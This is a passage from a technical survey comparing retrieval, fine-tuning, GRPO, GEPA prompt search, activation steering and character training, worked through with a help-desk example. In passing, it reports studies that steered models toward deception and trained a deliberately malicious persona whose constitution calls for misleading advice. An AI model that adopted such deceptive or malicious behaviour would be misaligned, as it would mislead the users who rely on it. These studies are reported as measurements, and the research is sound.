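Training on far more text improves the results. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Lampinen and colleagues' remedy on a much larger scale. They taught Qwen 2.5 7B the contents of 200 short Wikipedia passages, then asked it 974 questions about them without showing the passages. A language model rewrote each passage in seven ways, for example as a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. With 5 rewrites per passage, a number taken from earlier work, the trained model answered 58.2% of the questions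 correctly. With 27, it answered 70.7% correctly. They went up to 3,200 rewrites per passage, or about 120 million tokens in total.

That training set was about 4,000 times as long as the original passages, which total only about 30,000 tokens. A current model can take all of them in one prompt, and Eliav found almost perfect recall at twice that length. There is little reason to train on a collection this small. Training makes more sense for a large collection that rarely changes and that people ask about constantly. Tang and colleagues present training as a complement to retrieval.

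Retrieval has practical advantages beyond accuracy. When a team moves or a phone number changes, the firm edits one document. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source, while a retrieval system can show the employee the retrieved passage along with the answer. Training on raw documents can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. To avoid this, *DKL* (2026) describes training the base model on the documents and then merging the result into the version that follows instructions.

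*Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists the usual problems with retrieval. Splitting documents into pieces scatters the evidence, a search that returns a fixed number of passages may miss one that matters, and the passages compete for the model's attention. A question such as "Which of our suppliers have had two outages this year?" is hard for retrieval because the answer may depend on dozens of documents.

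For most help desks, then, facts such as who maintains the printers belong in documents that the software retrieves. Training is better suited to teaching the boundaries between categories, which thousands of old tickets illustrate. If the developer does both, the training examples should have the same format as the prompts the model will receive in use. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites evidence that training a model to do a task without examples can make it worse at learning from examples in its prompt.

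### Small trained models against large prompted ones

For a narrow task, a developer can also train a model hundreds of times smaller than the one they would otherwise prompt. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three small BERT-family models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 using F1, a score that drops with both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Labelled training examples | Best trained small model | Best prompted large model |
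|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| Short phrases, positive or negative | 47,144 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| News, 4 topics | 120,000 | 94.6% | 91.4% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 types | 560,000 | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The large models did best where the labels have an obvious meaning. Most readers can tell whether a film review is positive, but whether a story about a software company counts as business or technology depends on the labellers' conventions. Thousands of labelled examples convey these conventions better than a list of label names. The same explanation fits Gupta's results on IT tickets.

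Much of a trained model's lead may also come from using only permitted labels. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) tested a scheme with 51 subcategories. The fine-tuned model beat prompted frontier models, including GPT-5, by 15 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 7.4 points on real documents. It beat a properly prompted Qwen 3.5 27B by 8.7 points on the main categories and by 29.2 points on keeping to the list of subcategories. GPT-5 sometimes invented a subcategory. A developer can prevent that error without training by having the software allow only valid labels, as Bertsch and colleagues did in their classification tests. Training would therefore add less than 15 to 20 points to a well-built prompting system.

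Training can still have advantages over prompting when the output is as simple as yes or no. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), models had to decide whether a user's question was too ambiguous to answer without asking for more detail. GPT-OSS-20B with a LoRA adapter got 90.1% right, 10.7 percentage points more than GPT-4o, the best of the prompted models. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol flagged too many clear questions as ambiguous, while GPT-4o missed too many ambiguous ones. Training on hard examples of both clear and ambiguous questions shows a model where the developer wants the line between them, which a prompted model has to guess. A 3-billion-weight Granite model also improved over its own prompted version, so the gain came from training and not from a difference between models.

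Other results are more favorable to prompting. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that large models given no examples often matched or beat fine-tuned BERT-like models at classifying sentiment, topic and genre. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) found that prompted models usually performed worse than trained ones but came close when given a few examples, and it recommends choosing examples similar to the text being classified. A developer with good label definitions and only a few dozen examples may therefore lose little by prompting instead of fine-tuning.

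The choice can vary from ticket to ticket. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a small fine-tuned model sorted survey responses and passed on to GPT-3.5 only those where its own confidence was below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the running cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the arrangement works with any pair of models, as long as the small model's confidence reliably indicates when it is wrong.

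## Learning from scored attempts by prompt search or reinforcement learning

A firm with no approved replies to train on may still be able to score a model's attempts, as the help desk can for category and format. A developer can use these scores to adjust the weights by reinforcement learning, or keep the weights fixed and search for a better prompt.

### How GRPO turns scores into weight changes

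Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), described earlier, compares several attempts at the same ticket. An attempt with score rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal. Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

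Suppose the right category earns half a point and a valid format earns the other half. Four attempts at one ticket might give these results:

| Attempt | Category | Format | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Valid | 1 | +1.41 |
| 2 | Right | Broken | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | Valid | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | Broken | 0 | −1.41 |

The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354. Attempts 2 and 3 each got a different half of the job right, but the model learns nothing from them because the score doesn't record which half.

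Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give the last attempt an advantage of −1.73, and so do scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty described earlier, training maximizes

average score − β × D(new ‖ old)

The best possible result has an exact formula. Let r(y) be the score of answer y, and define a reweighted version of the old model:

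target(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β × log Z − β × D(new ‖ target)

The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the new model equals the target.

Suppose the old model gets a ticket right 10% of the time, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of right answers by exp(2), or 7.4, which raises their share to 45%. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the share is 99.96%. Answers with equal scores keep their old proportions, so if the old model thanked the sender formally three times as often as casually, and tone doesn't affect the score, the target keeps that three-to-one ratio.

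Training towards this target only reweights answers the model can already give. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero, and one with a probability of one in a billion would rise to only about one in 45,000 with β at 0.1. A program that samples a dozen attempts per ticket would almost never draw that answer anyway. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) notes that developers who train with LoRA often leave out the penalty. Without it, any mixture of top-scoring answers is equally good, however far it is from the old model's usual answers.

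A prompt also changes how likely a fixed model is to give each answer, but a developer can make only the changes that some text produces, and finding that text is difficult.

### How GEPA searches for a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a search method that uses written comments as well as scores. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, splits the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set. It scores a simple starting prompt on the selection set, then repeats these steps:

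1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Run it on three examples from the feedback set. Record the attempts, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message.
3. Give these records and the current prompt to a language model, which diagnoses the failures in words and writes a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three examples and discard it unless the score improves.
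5. Score a surviving prompt on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. In the help desk example, attempt 2 would get a comment that its format was broken, and attempt 3 a comment that its category was wrong. The new prompt could address both problems, while GRPO would learn nothing from either attempt.

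The choice in step 1 matters because a search that always improves the top prompt can get stuck on variations of one idea. GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one selection example, unless another prompt makes it redundant. These made-up scores show how it chooses:

| Prompt | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
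| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

Prompt A is best or tied for best on three tickets and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5, B with probability 2/5, and never C. In a test on four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always picking the top prompt raised it by 6.1.

The resulting prompts can be long. For one task, the starting prompt was a one-line request for a search query. GEPA expanded it to explain that the query should find documents the first search had missed, and added examples, such as searching for a whole region when the first result covers only one parish.

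### GEPA compared with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues ran both methods on six tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model:

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | Rollouts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: finding the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
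| IFBench: exact rules for the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average lead of 6 points over GRPO comes mostly from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, the lead averages less than 1 point. GRPO won only on AIME 2025, by 6 points, or nine of 150 answers. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math is about one question.

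The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Over its whole search, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts on the selection set.

According to the paper's appendix, GRPO trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices. It ran for 500 steps, each with four problems and 12 attempts per problem. The rank probably didn't limit GRPO, since Schulman found that even rank 1 can be enough for reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues tried full fine-tuning on a simpler version of HoVer and found a similar gap. They tested several learning rates by hand.

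GRPO might still have done better with more training or a different setup. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that recent projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. According to their appendix, they also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If those were training steps, the weights changed only 25 times. The GRPO code came from *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025), which describes a later variant with a different loss and better-tuned group and batch sizes. On HoVer with the same model, that variant found 75.3% of the needed articles, while the earlier version found 71.0%.

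GEPA also had more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA and HoVer, its feedback listed the articles the system still had to find, while GRPO received only a numerical score. The comparison therefore reflects the richer feedback as well as the difference between changing a prompt and changing weights.

### Longer training and a combined method

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, trained for much longer and found that weight updates overtook prompt search. Agrawal was also one of this paper's three lead authors. The paper introduces fast-slow training, which alternates between prompt search (the "fast" part) and weight updates (the "slow" part).

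In the standard setup, GEPA updates a pool of four or eight prompts every six training steps, using the model's current weights. Reinforcement learning then spreads each problem's eight attempts over these prompts and compares them all in one group. An attempt can therefore get a high advantage because its prompt was better or because it was better than other attempts with the same prompt.

The main tests cover CodeIO (predicting what a Python function returns), mathematics, and HoVer-hard (writing a follow-up search to check a claim). To estimate where each method would level off, Tiwari and colleagues fitted a curve to its accuracy:

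accuracy after C steps = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting accuracy and A the ceiling. M is the step at which the model is halfway between them, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. The fitted ceilings, with measured results where the paper compares all the methods, are:

| Task | Prompt search, measured | Reinforcement learning, measured | Fast-slow, measured | Reinforcement learning, ceiling | Fast-slow, ceiling |
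|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 30.2% | 41.4% | 43.7% | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| HoVer-hard | 10.1% | 19.7% | 22.9% | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Mathematics | – | – | – | 46.4% | 49.2% |

Without any optimization, the model scored 22.8% on CodeIO and 2.6% on HoVer-hard, so prompt search helped, but much less than training the weights. The ceilings are extrapolations and therefore somewhat uncertain. On HoVer-hard, reinforcement learning's best measured result is higher than its fitted ceiling, and fast-slow training's measured lead is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 7.7 between the fitted ceilings.

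Fast-slow training reached reinforcement learning's best score in a third of the steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard. It used about half as many rollouts on those tasks, including the extra ones GEPA needs, and 16% fewer in mathematics. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the one being trained, wrote the prompt revisions, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger model.

### Why the results differ

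The difference in budget explains much of the apparent conflict. Tiwari and colleagues used 256 rollouts per step on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, so 24,000 rollouts would have covered only 94 steps. They measured their CodeIO results after 1,100 steps, or about 280,000 rollouts. Zhang and colleagues also found that prompt search improves quickly and then levels off. Neither GEPA paper trains GRPO for longer on the original six tasks, so we don't know whether longer training would have closed the 19-point gap on HotpotQA.

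The tasks also differ. Agrawal and colleagues' HoVer system has two steps that write searches and two that summarize documents, and GEPA could improve the prompt for each step. HoVer-hard needs only one search query, and the untrained model almost always fails at the task.

Which method works better also depends on the model. With Qwen3 8B, prompt search did best on finding documents and worst on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite with larger models and their own search method, which resembles GEPA. With DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, prompt search beat reinforcement learning on two of three mathematics tests. With gpt-oss-120b, reinforcement learning scored 44.2% on a search task, compared with 34.0% for prompt search. One plausible explanation is that a large model can act on advice such as "consider using Möbius inversion", while a small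 one may need training to carry it out.

### When prompt search works

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, tested GEPA independently on Qwen3 4B. It raised the score on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1% but left AIME 2025 unchanged at about 47%. Their explanation is that prompt search needs to tell good prompts from bad ones, and chance can hide the difference. When many prompts each get M attempts at one problem, the variance of their observed scores is approximately

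average of p × (1 − p) / M + variance of p

where p is a prompt's true chance of success. The first term is noise from the random attempts, and the second is the real difference between prompts.

If half the prompts succeed 50% of the time and half succeed 60% of the time, the variance between their true success rates is 0.0025. With one attempt per prompt, the variance from noise is 0.245, and it takes about 100 attempts per prompt to reduce it to 0.0025. If the success rates are 20% and 80%, two attempts per prompt are enough to make the noise no larger than the real variance. AIME resembles the first case and IFBench the second.

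Adding problems helps only if the same prompts do well on most of them. In mathematics, a prompt that helps with one problem often hurts on another, so the differences between prompts cancel out. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a prompt-writing model on just two AIME 2024 problems that separated good prompts from bad ones. The resulting prompt raised AIME 2025 accuracy to 54.0%. Other small selections gave between 45.0% and 50.1%, so accuracy depends heavily on which problems are chosen. Format rules and category definitions apply to every help-desk ticket, which makes them better targets for prompt search than competition mathematics.

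In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA on two newer models. On 250 mathematics problems, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 85.2% to 90.8%. They attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to the model giving its final answers in a form that the scoring program accepts. GEPA didn't improve either model on HotpotQA. This doesn't contradict Agrawal and colleagues' large gain, because here the prompt already contained the relevant paragraphs, so the models didn't have to search for them.

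Giummarra and colleagues also warn about chance gains during the search. If GEPA tests k prompts on n examples and keeps the best, the winner will appear better than the starting prompt by roughly

(s / √n) × √(2 × ln k)

even when no prompt is really better. Here s is the standard deviation of the difference in score per example. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts, 100 examples and s at 0.181, this comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's apparent gain was 1.3 points, and on new questions the prompt scored 0.8 points lower than the original. A help desk should therefore keep some tickets out of the search and test the final prompt on them.

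Prompt search with a very small budget can return the starting prompt unchanged. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), this happened in 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a budget of 250, but in only 5% of runs with a budget of 1,000.

GEPA can also memorize its training examples. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and to 195 after a second. The additions were mostly lessons about particular tasks, and the prompt from the first set hurt performance on the second. But a developer can read such a prompt and delete the parts that are too specific.

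Evidence on whether optimized prompts work on other models is mixed. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompts worked best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used in the search, but hand-written prompts did better on both tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

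### Optimizing prompts and weights together

The simplest way to combine prompt search and reinforcement learning is to run one after the other. Tiwari and colleagues first optimized a prompt, then trained the weights with that prompt fixed. This did no better than reinforcement learning alone, scoring 41.5% against 41.4% on CodeIO and 19.3% against 19.7% on HoVer-hard. Giving the prompt search a much larger budget on HoVer-hard didn't help. The optimized prompt gave the model a better start, but reinforcement learning alone eventually taught it the same things.

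Searching for a prompt after training worked better, though alternating still won. These results come from separate evaluations, so they differ from the ones above:

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 38.1% | 16.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, then prompt search | 39.3% | 19.3% |
| Fast-slow training | 43.1% | 21.2% |
| Fast-slow training, tested without its optimized prompt | 25.1% | 11.6% |

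The last row shows a drawback of fast-slow training. The weights and the prompt adapt to each other, so the model loses much of its skill without that prompt. When Tiwari and colleagues replaced the prompt with one optimized for the original model, the model scored 17.9% on HoVer-hard. A firm that uses this method has to store and update the weights and prompt together.

A related method from Zhang and colleagues, who work independently of the GEPA team, runs several prompts side by side during reinforcement learning and uses the same attempts to update the weights and rank the prompts. The original version of the model then rewrites the most successful prompt, so the method doesn't need a stronger model to write prompts. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it raised accuracy from 56.3% to 60.6% on AIME 2025 and from 38.8% to 45.1% on a harder mathematics test. On the search task,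 which had only 64 test problems, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 48.6%.

Prompt search is especially helpful when the model starts with almost no successes. Tiwari and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B a puzzle that required finding a path through a network. In a preliminary test, it solved none of 50 puzzles with 16 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning alone therefore made almost no progress for about 250 steps. GEPA, the prompt search method, could still learn from comments on where each path went wrong. Its prompts produced a few successes for reinforcement learning to build on, and scores began to rise after about 50 steps.

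### Drift and learning a second task

When the prompt carries part of what the model has to learn, the weights may need to change less. At equal scores, fast-slow training had up to 70% lower KL divergence from the original model than reinforcement learning alone. On medical questions scored by a judge model, OLMo 3 7B ended with a divergence of 0.059, compared with 0.071 for reinforcement learning alone, and also scored higher. There was no reduction in mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model they used for mathematics was too weak at following instructions to benefit much from its prompts.

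They then tested how well the trained models could learn a new task by giving models trained on mathematics or physics 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard. Of the models trained on physics, the one from fast-slow training reached 24.2% and the one from reinforcement learning reached 19.9%. Of those trained on mathematics, the one from reinforcement learning fell to almost 0% within 40 steps and stayed there, while the one from fast-slow training learned almost as well as an untrained model.

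Tiwari and colleagues attribute this advantage partly to the smaller change in the weights, but their own results suggest that this isn't the main reason. The advantage was largest after mathematics, where fast-slow training hadn't reduced the divergence at a given score. In another test, they trained a model on HoVer, CodeIO and physics in turn, for 200 steps each. These were the final scores on CodeIO:

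| Method | CodeIO |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With a KL penalty | 20.2% |
| With some examples from earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| With one prompt search at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| Fast-slow training | 40.6% |

The KL penalty was small, so a stronger one might have helped. But a single prompt search for each new task recovered most of the difference, which suggests that having a suitable prompt mattered more than keeping the weights close to the original. Task order also mattered. When HoVer came last instead of first, reinforcement learning alone scored higher on it than fast-slow training (49.0% to 45.6%), although fast-slow training still had the higher average over the three tasks.

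## Controlling tone and character by prompt, steering or training

Tone, persona and stated values have no single right answer, so researchers usually measure them with ratings from a judge model or with a classifier trained to recognize them. They also compare prompting and fine-tuning with a third method, activation steering, which changes the model's internal state while it runs.

### How activation steering works

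Each layer of a model passes on a vector for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers. Together they make up the model's internal state, which steering changes in three steps:

1. Collect contrasting answers, such as warm and curt replies to the same tickets, and record the vectors at one layer as the model processes them.
2. Average the vectors for each kind of reply and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector w.
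3. While the model writes a new answer, add a multiple of w to its vectors at that layer.

As formulas, the last two steps are

w = average(warm) − average(curt)

new state = old state + strength × w

If the vectors had only three numbers, the warm replies might average (2, 1, 0) and the curt ones (0, 1, 1), so their difference w would be (2, 0, −1). Adding w at a strength of 0.5 would change a state of (1, 3, 2) to (2, 3, 1.5).

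Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, and setting its strength to zero immediately restores the original behavior. A LoRA adapter's correction depends on the input, whereas a steering vector is the same for every token of every input. In a warm reply, the vector is therefore applied as strongly to a serial number as to the greeting. Like soft prompts, steering is rarely possible with closed models.

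### Evoking a trait on request

Bas and Novak's *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors. The prompts simply told Llama 3.1 8B who it was, and GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the behavior.

| Type of behavior | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
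| Character types, such as pirates | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the knowledge that a particular character needs. Results for formatting were mixed. For example, steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

Steered answers were also less coherent than prompted ones (49.3 on average, compared with about 88) and less relevant to the question (44.0, compared with about 80). As steering strength increased, expression of the trait rose and then fell, while coherence fell throughout and came close to zero at the highest strengths. The averages cover all trials, so a carefully chosen strength might do considerably better. Developers have to find that strength by testing, because the distance between the contrasting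 examples did not predict how well steering worked.

Bas and Novak list fine-tuning among their methods but report no results for it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared all three methods on sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote a prompt for evoking it and 72 example answers for training. The tested model then answered ordinary instructions while trying to work the concept in. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

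score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Points of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A model that writes only about the bridge and ignores the question therefore gets nothing. These are the averages over two sets of concepts for each model:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trains a small correction to internal states) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
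| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steering by difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Prompting tied with the best training method on the smaller model but did far better on the larger one, probably because the larger model was better at following instructions. Full fine-tuning was tested on only the first 20 concepts.

More recent work has improved steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering methods to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's internal state. This beat both prompting and LoRA on one set of concepts for each model, although the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "shift adapter" that came within 6% of a rank-8 LoRA adapter on Gemma 2 2B. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got close to AxBench's LoRA score with sparse autoencoders,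 networks that split internal states into many separate features. Sparse autoencoders had done badly in the original comparison, but improved when the features were chosen and labelled more carefully.

Simple prompts remain highly competitive. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on Gemma 2 9B and reported a score of 1.08 with prompts that averaged just 93 tokens.

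AxBench is a limited guide to tone, though. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench's concepts are often very narrow and that its test instructions were not designed to test them. Personality traits are closer to what a help desk wants to control. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) cites earlier results on how far each method could separate high from low levels of a trait. Prompting averaged 2.6, supervised fine-tuning 2.7 and DPO 2.9, so training added little when nobody was trying to counteract the prompt.

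### A recipe for character training

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI shape their assistants' personas through character training, but they haven't published full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas each, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. The recipe has three stages:

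1. Write a constitution for the persona. This is a list of about ten statements in the first person, such as that the assistant isn't afraid to tease people gently.
2. Put the constitution in the system prompt of a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and have it answer a set of questions in character. Have the smaller model answer the same questions without the constitution. Then train the smaller model with DPO, using GLM's answers as the better ones and its own as the worse ones.
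3. Have the resulting model write 12,000 transcripts in character, then fine-tune it on them. Of these, 10,000 are replies to ten requests for self-description, such as writing a biography of itself. The other 2,000 are ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model.

The second stage is a form of context distillation, because the trained model never receives the constitution. This stage uses about 6 million tokens of training data per persona, and the third uses about 8 million. Maiya and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter with α at 128 in each stage, then merged the two. The transcripts are meant to fill in details that the constitution's ten statements leave out.

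To see how far training had changed the models, Maiya and colleagues told them to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had a judge identify the choice. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits and ranked the traits by how often a model preferred them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. Training also made the models less likely to choose traits that clashed with the persona, even though the constitutions described only the wanted behavior.

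Lambert (2025), one of the paper's authors, says in *Opening the black box of character training* that giving a model a personality is easy, and that the hard part is making sure the data matches what the developer intends. He also reports that Qwen's personality was harder to change than Llama's or Gemma's.

### When users ask the model to drop its role

Maiya and colleagues tested how robust the personas were by adding eight instructions to 500 questions. One told the model not to role-play and to respond naturally, and another asked for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the persona from the answer.

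Personas from system prompts broke most easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning did best on average, and training on the transcripts gave better results than DPO alone.

A second test started with an answer from the original, untrained model. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The bland first answer tempted it to go on in the same style. These are the classifier's F1 scores for the second answer:

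| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and transcripts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The first test favors training in two ways. First, some of the eight instructions are to respond as the model's real self. For a trained model, that can mean the persona, so it can obey and stay in character. Second, the system prompt in the comparison described the persona but did not include an instruction to maintain it if a user objected. A developer who expects objections would add that instruction, and it might help.

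Resisting the user isn't always desirable either. Some of the instructions ask only for a neutral tone, and a model that stays sarcastic has ignored a reasonable request. If an employee with a broken laptop asks a help desk assistant to skip the pleasantries, it should.

Robustness may also depend on the persona. *Character training side effects* found that a model trained to be loving withstood various opening prompts better than the same model trained to be malicious.

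### Personas outside chat

The effect of character training can weaken when the model does a different kind of work. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* describes a replication with ten of the personas. In ordinary chat, the classifier identified them with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94, close to the original results. When the same models worked as agents, using software tools to complete a task and send an email, the scores on the email text fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

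Chance is about 0.09, so some of the persona survived. The transcripts still helped, since models trained with DPO alone scored only 0.18 to 0.26. The classifier was trained on chat answers, so it might recognize a persona less easily in an email. To check this, the author asked the models for the same emails without the tools and agent instructions. Most of the drop came from the agent setup and a smaller part from the email format. A firm whose assistant both chats with staff and updates tickets should therefore test its tone in both settings.

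### Coherence and general skills

Maiya and colleagues also had GLM 4.5 Air compare pairs of answers and choose the more coherent one, given the persona. The table shows how often it preferred the fully trained model:

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| DPO only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

With Gemma, training beats prompting by about the margin of error. Maiya and colleagues say that Gemma exaggerated its prompted personas less than the other two models did. The judge model also wrote the preferred answers for DPO, so it may favor models trained to write as it does. Human raters would make the result more convincing.

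Steering was awkward to tune because each model needed a different strength to produce similar behavior (0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma). When the strength was too high, answers became exaggerated or incoherent, and one sarcastic reply about vaccines turned into a long chain of capitalized words. Training, by contrast, used the same settings for every model.

Maiya and colleagues tested three personas on five standard tests and report no loss of general ability, except in the malicious one. On a broad knowledge test, that persona lowered Llama's score from 67.4% to 53.9%. Some of the wrong answers may reflect its constitution, which calls for misleading advice, rather than a loss of ability.

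Their own results are more mixed than this summary. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen fell from 54.7% to about 47% with either well-meaning persona. On a test of common sense, it rose from about 60% to 70%. Both changes are much larger than the margin of error, so a developer should test a trained persona on the skills the job requires.

### Why the comparisons seem to disagree

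The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks prompting, steering and training in order of increasing effect and effort. It says prompting works surprisingly well but isn't stable. AxBench seems to contradict the ranking, because prompting scored highest and simple steering scored far lower.

The two claims are about different situations, since AxBench measures whether a method can produce a concept when the user's instruction doesn't oppose it, while Maiya and colleagues measure whether a persona survives when the user does oppose it. As with the help desk's rules, a user can dispute a persona written in the prompt, but a persona trained into the model leaves no text there to dispute.

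Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tested both bringing out and suppressing AxBench's concepts. Their method, RePS, trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. The loss favors the answer with the concept when the steering vector is added to the model's internal state, and the other answer when the vector's direction is removed from that state. The same vector can therefore be used for both purposes. They also used this kind of training for LoRA adapters.

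RePS was better than earlier trained methods at making Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights express a concept, but it still did worse than prompting. When the models were supposed to suppress a concept and users tried to trick them into mentioning it, prompts often failed, while the trained methods kept working. This supports the explanation, because the ranking changed with the user's behavior while the models and concepts stayed similar.

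The amount of training may also matter. AxBench fine-tuned its models on 72 answers per concept, while Maiya and colleagues used about 14 million tokens per persona. AxBench shows that a prompt beats a small amount of training at evoking narrow concepts, but not how prompting would compare with a full character-training recipe on the same test.

### Changing a persona while the model runs

A prompt can give each user a different persona and change it mid-conversation. A help desk could change a few sentences of the prompt to give engineers short, plain replies and new employees more patient ones. By contrast, Maiya and colleagues needed a separate training run for each of their 33 combinations of model and persona.

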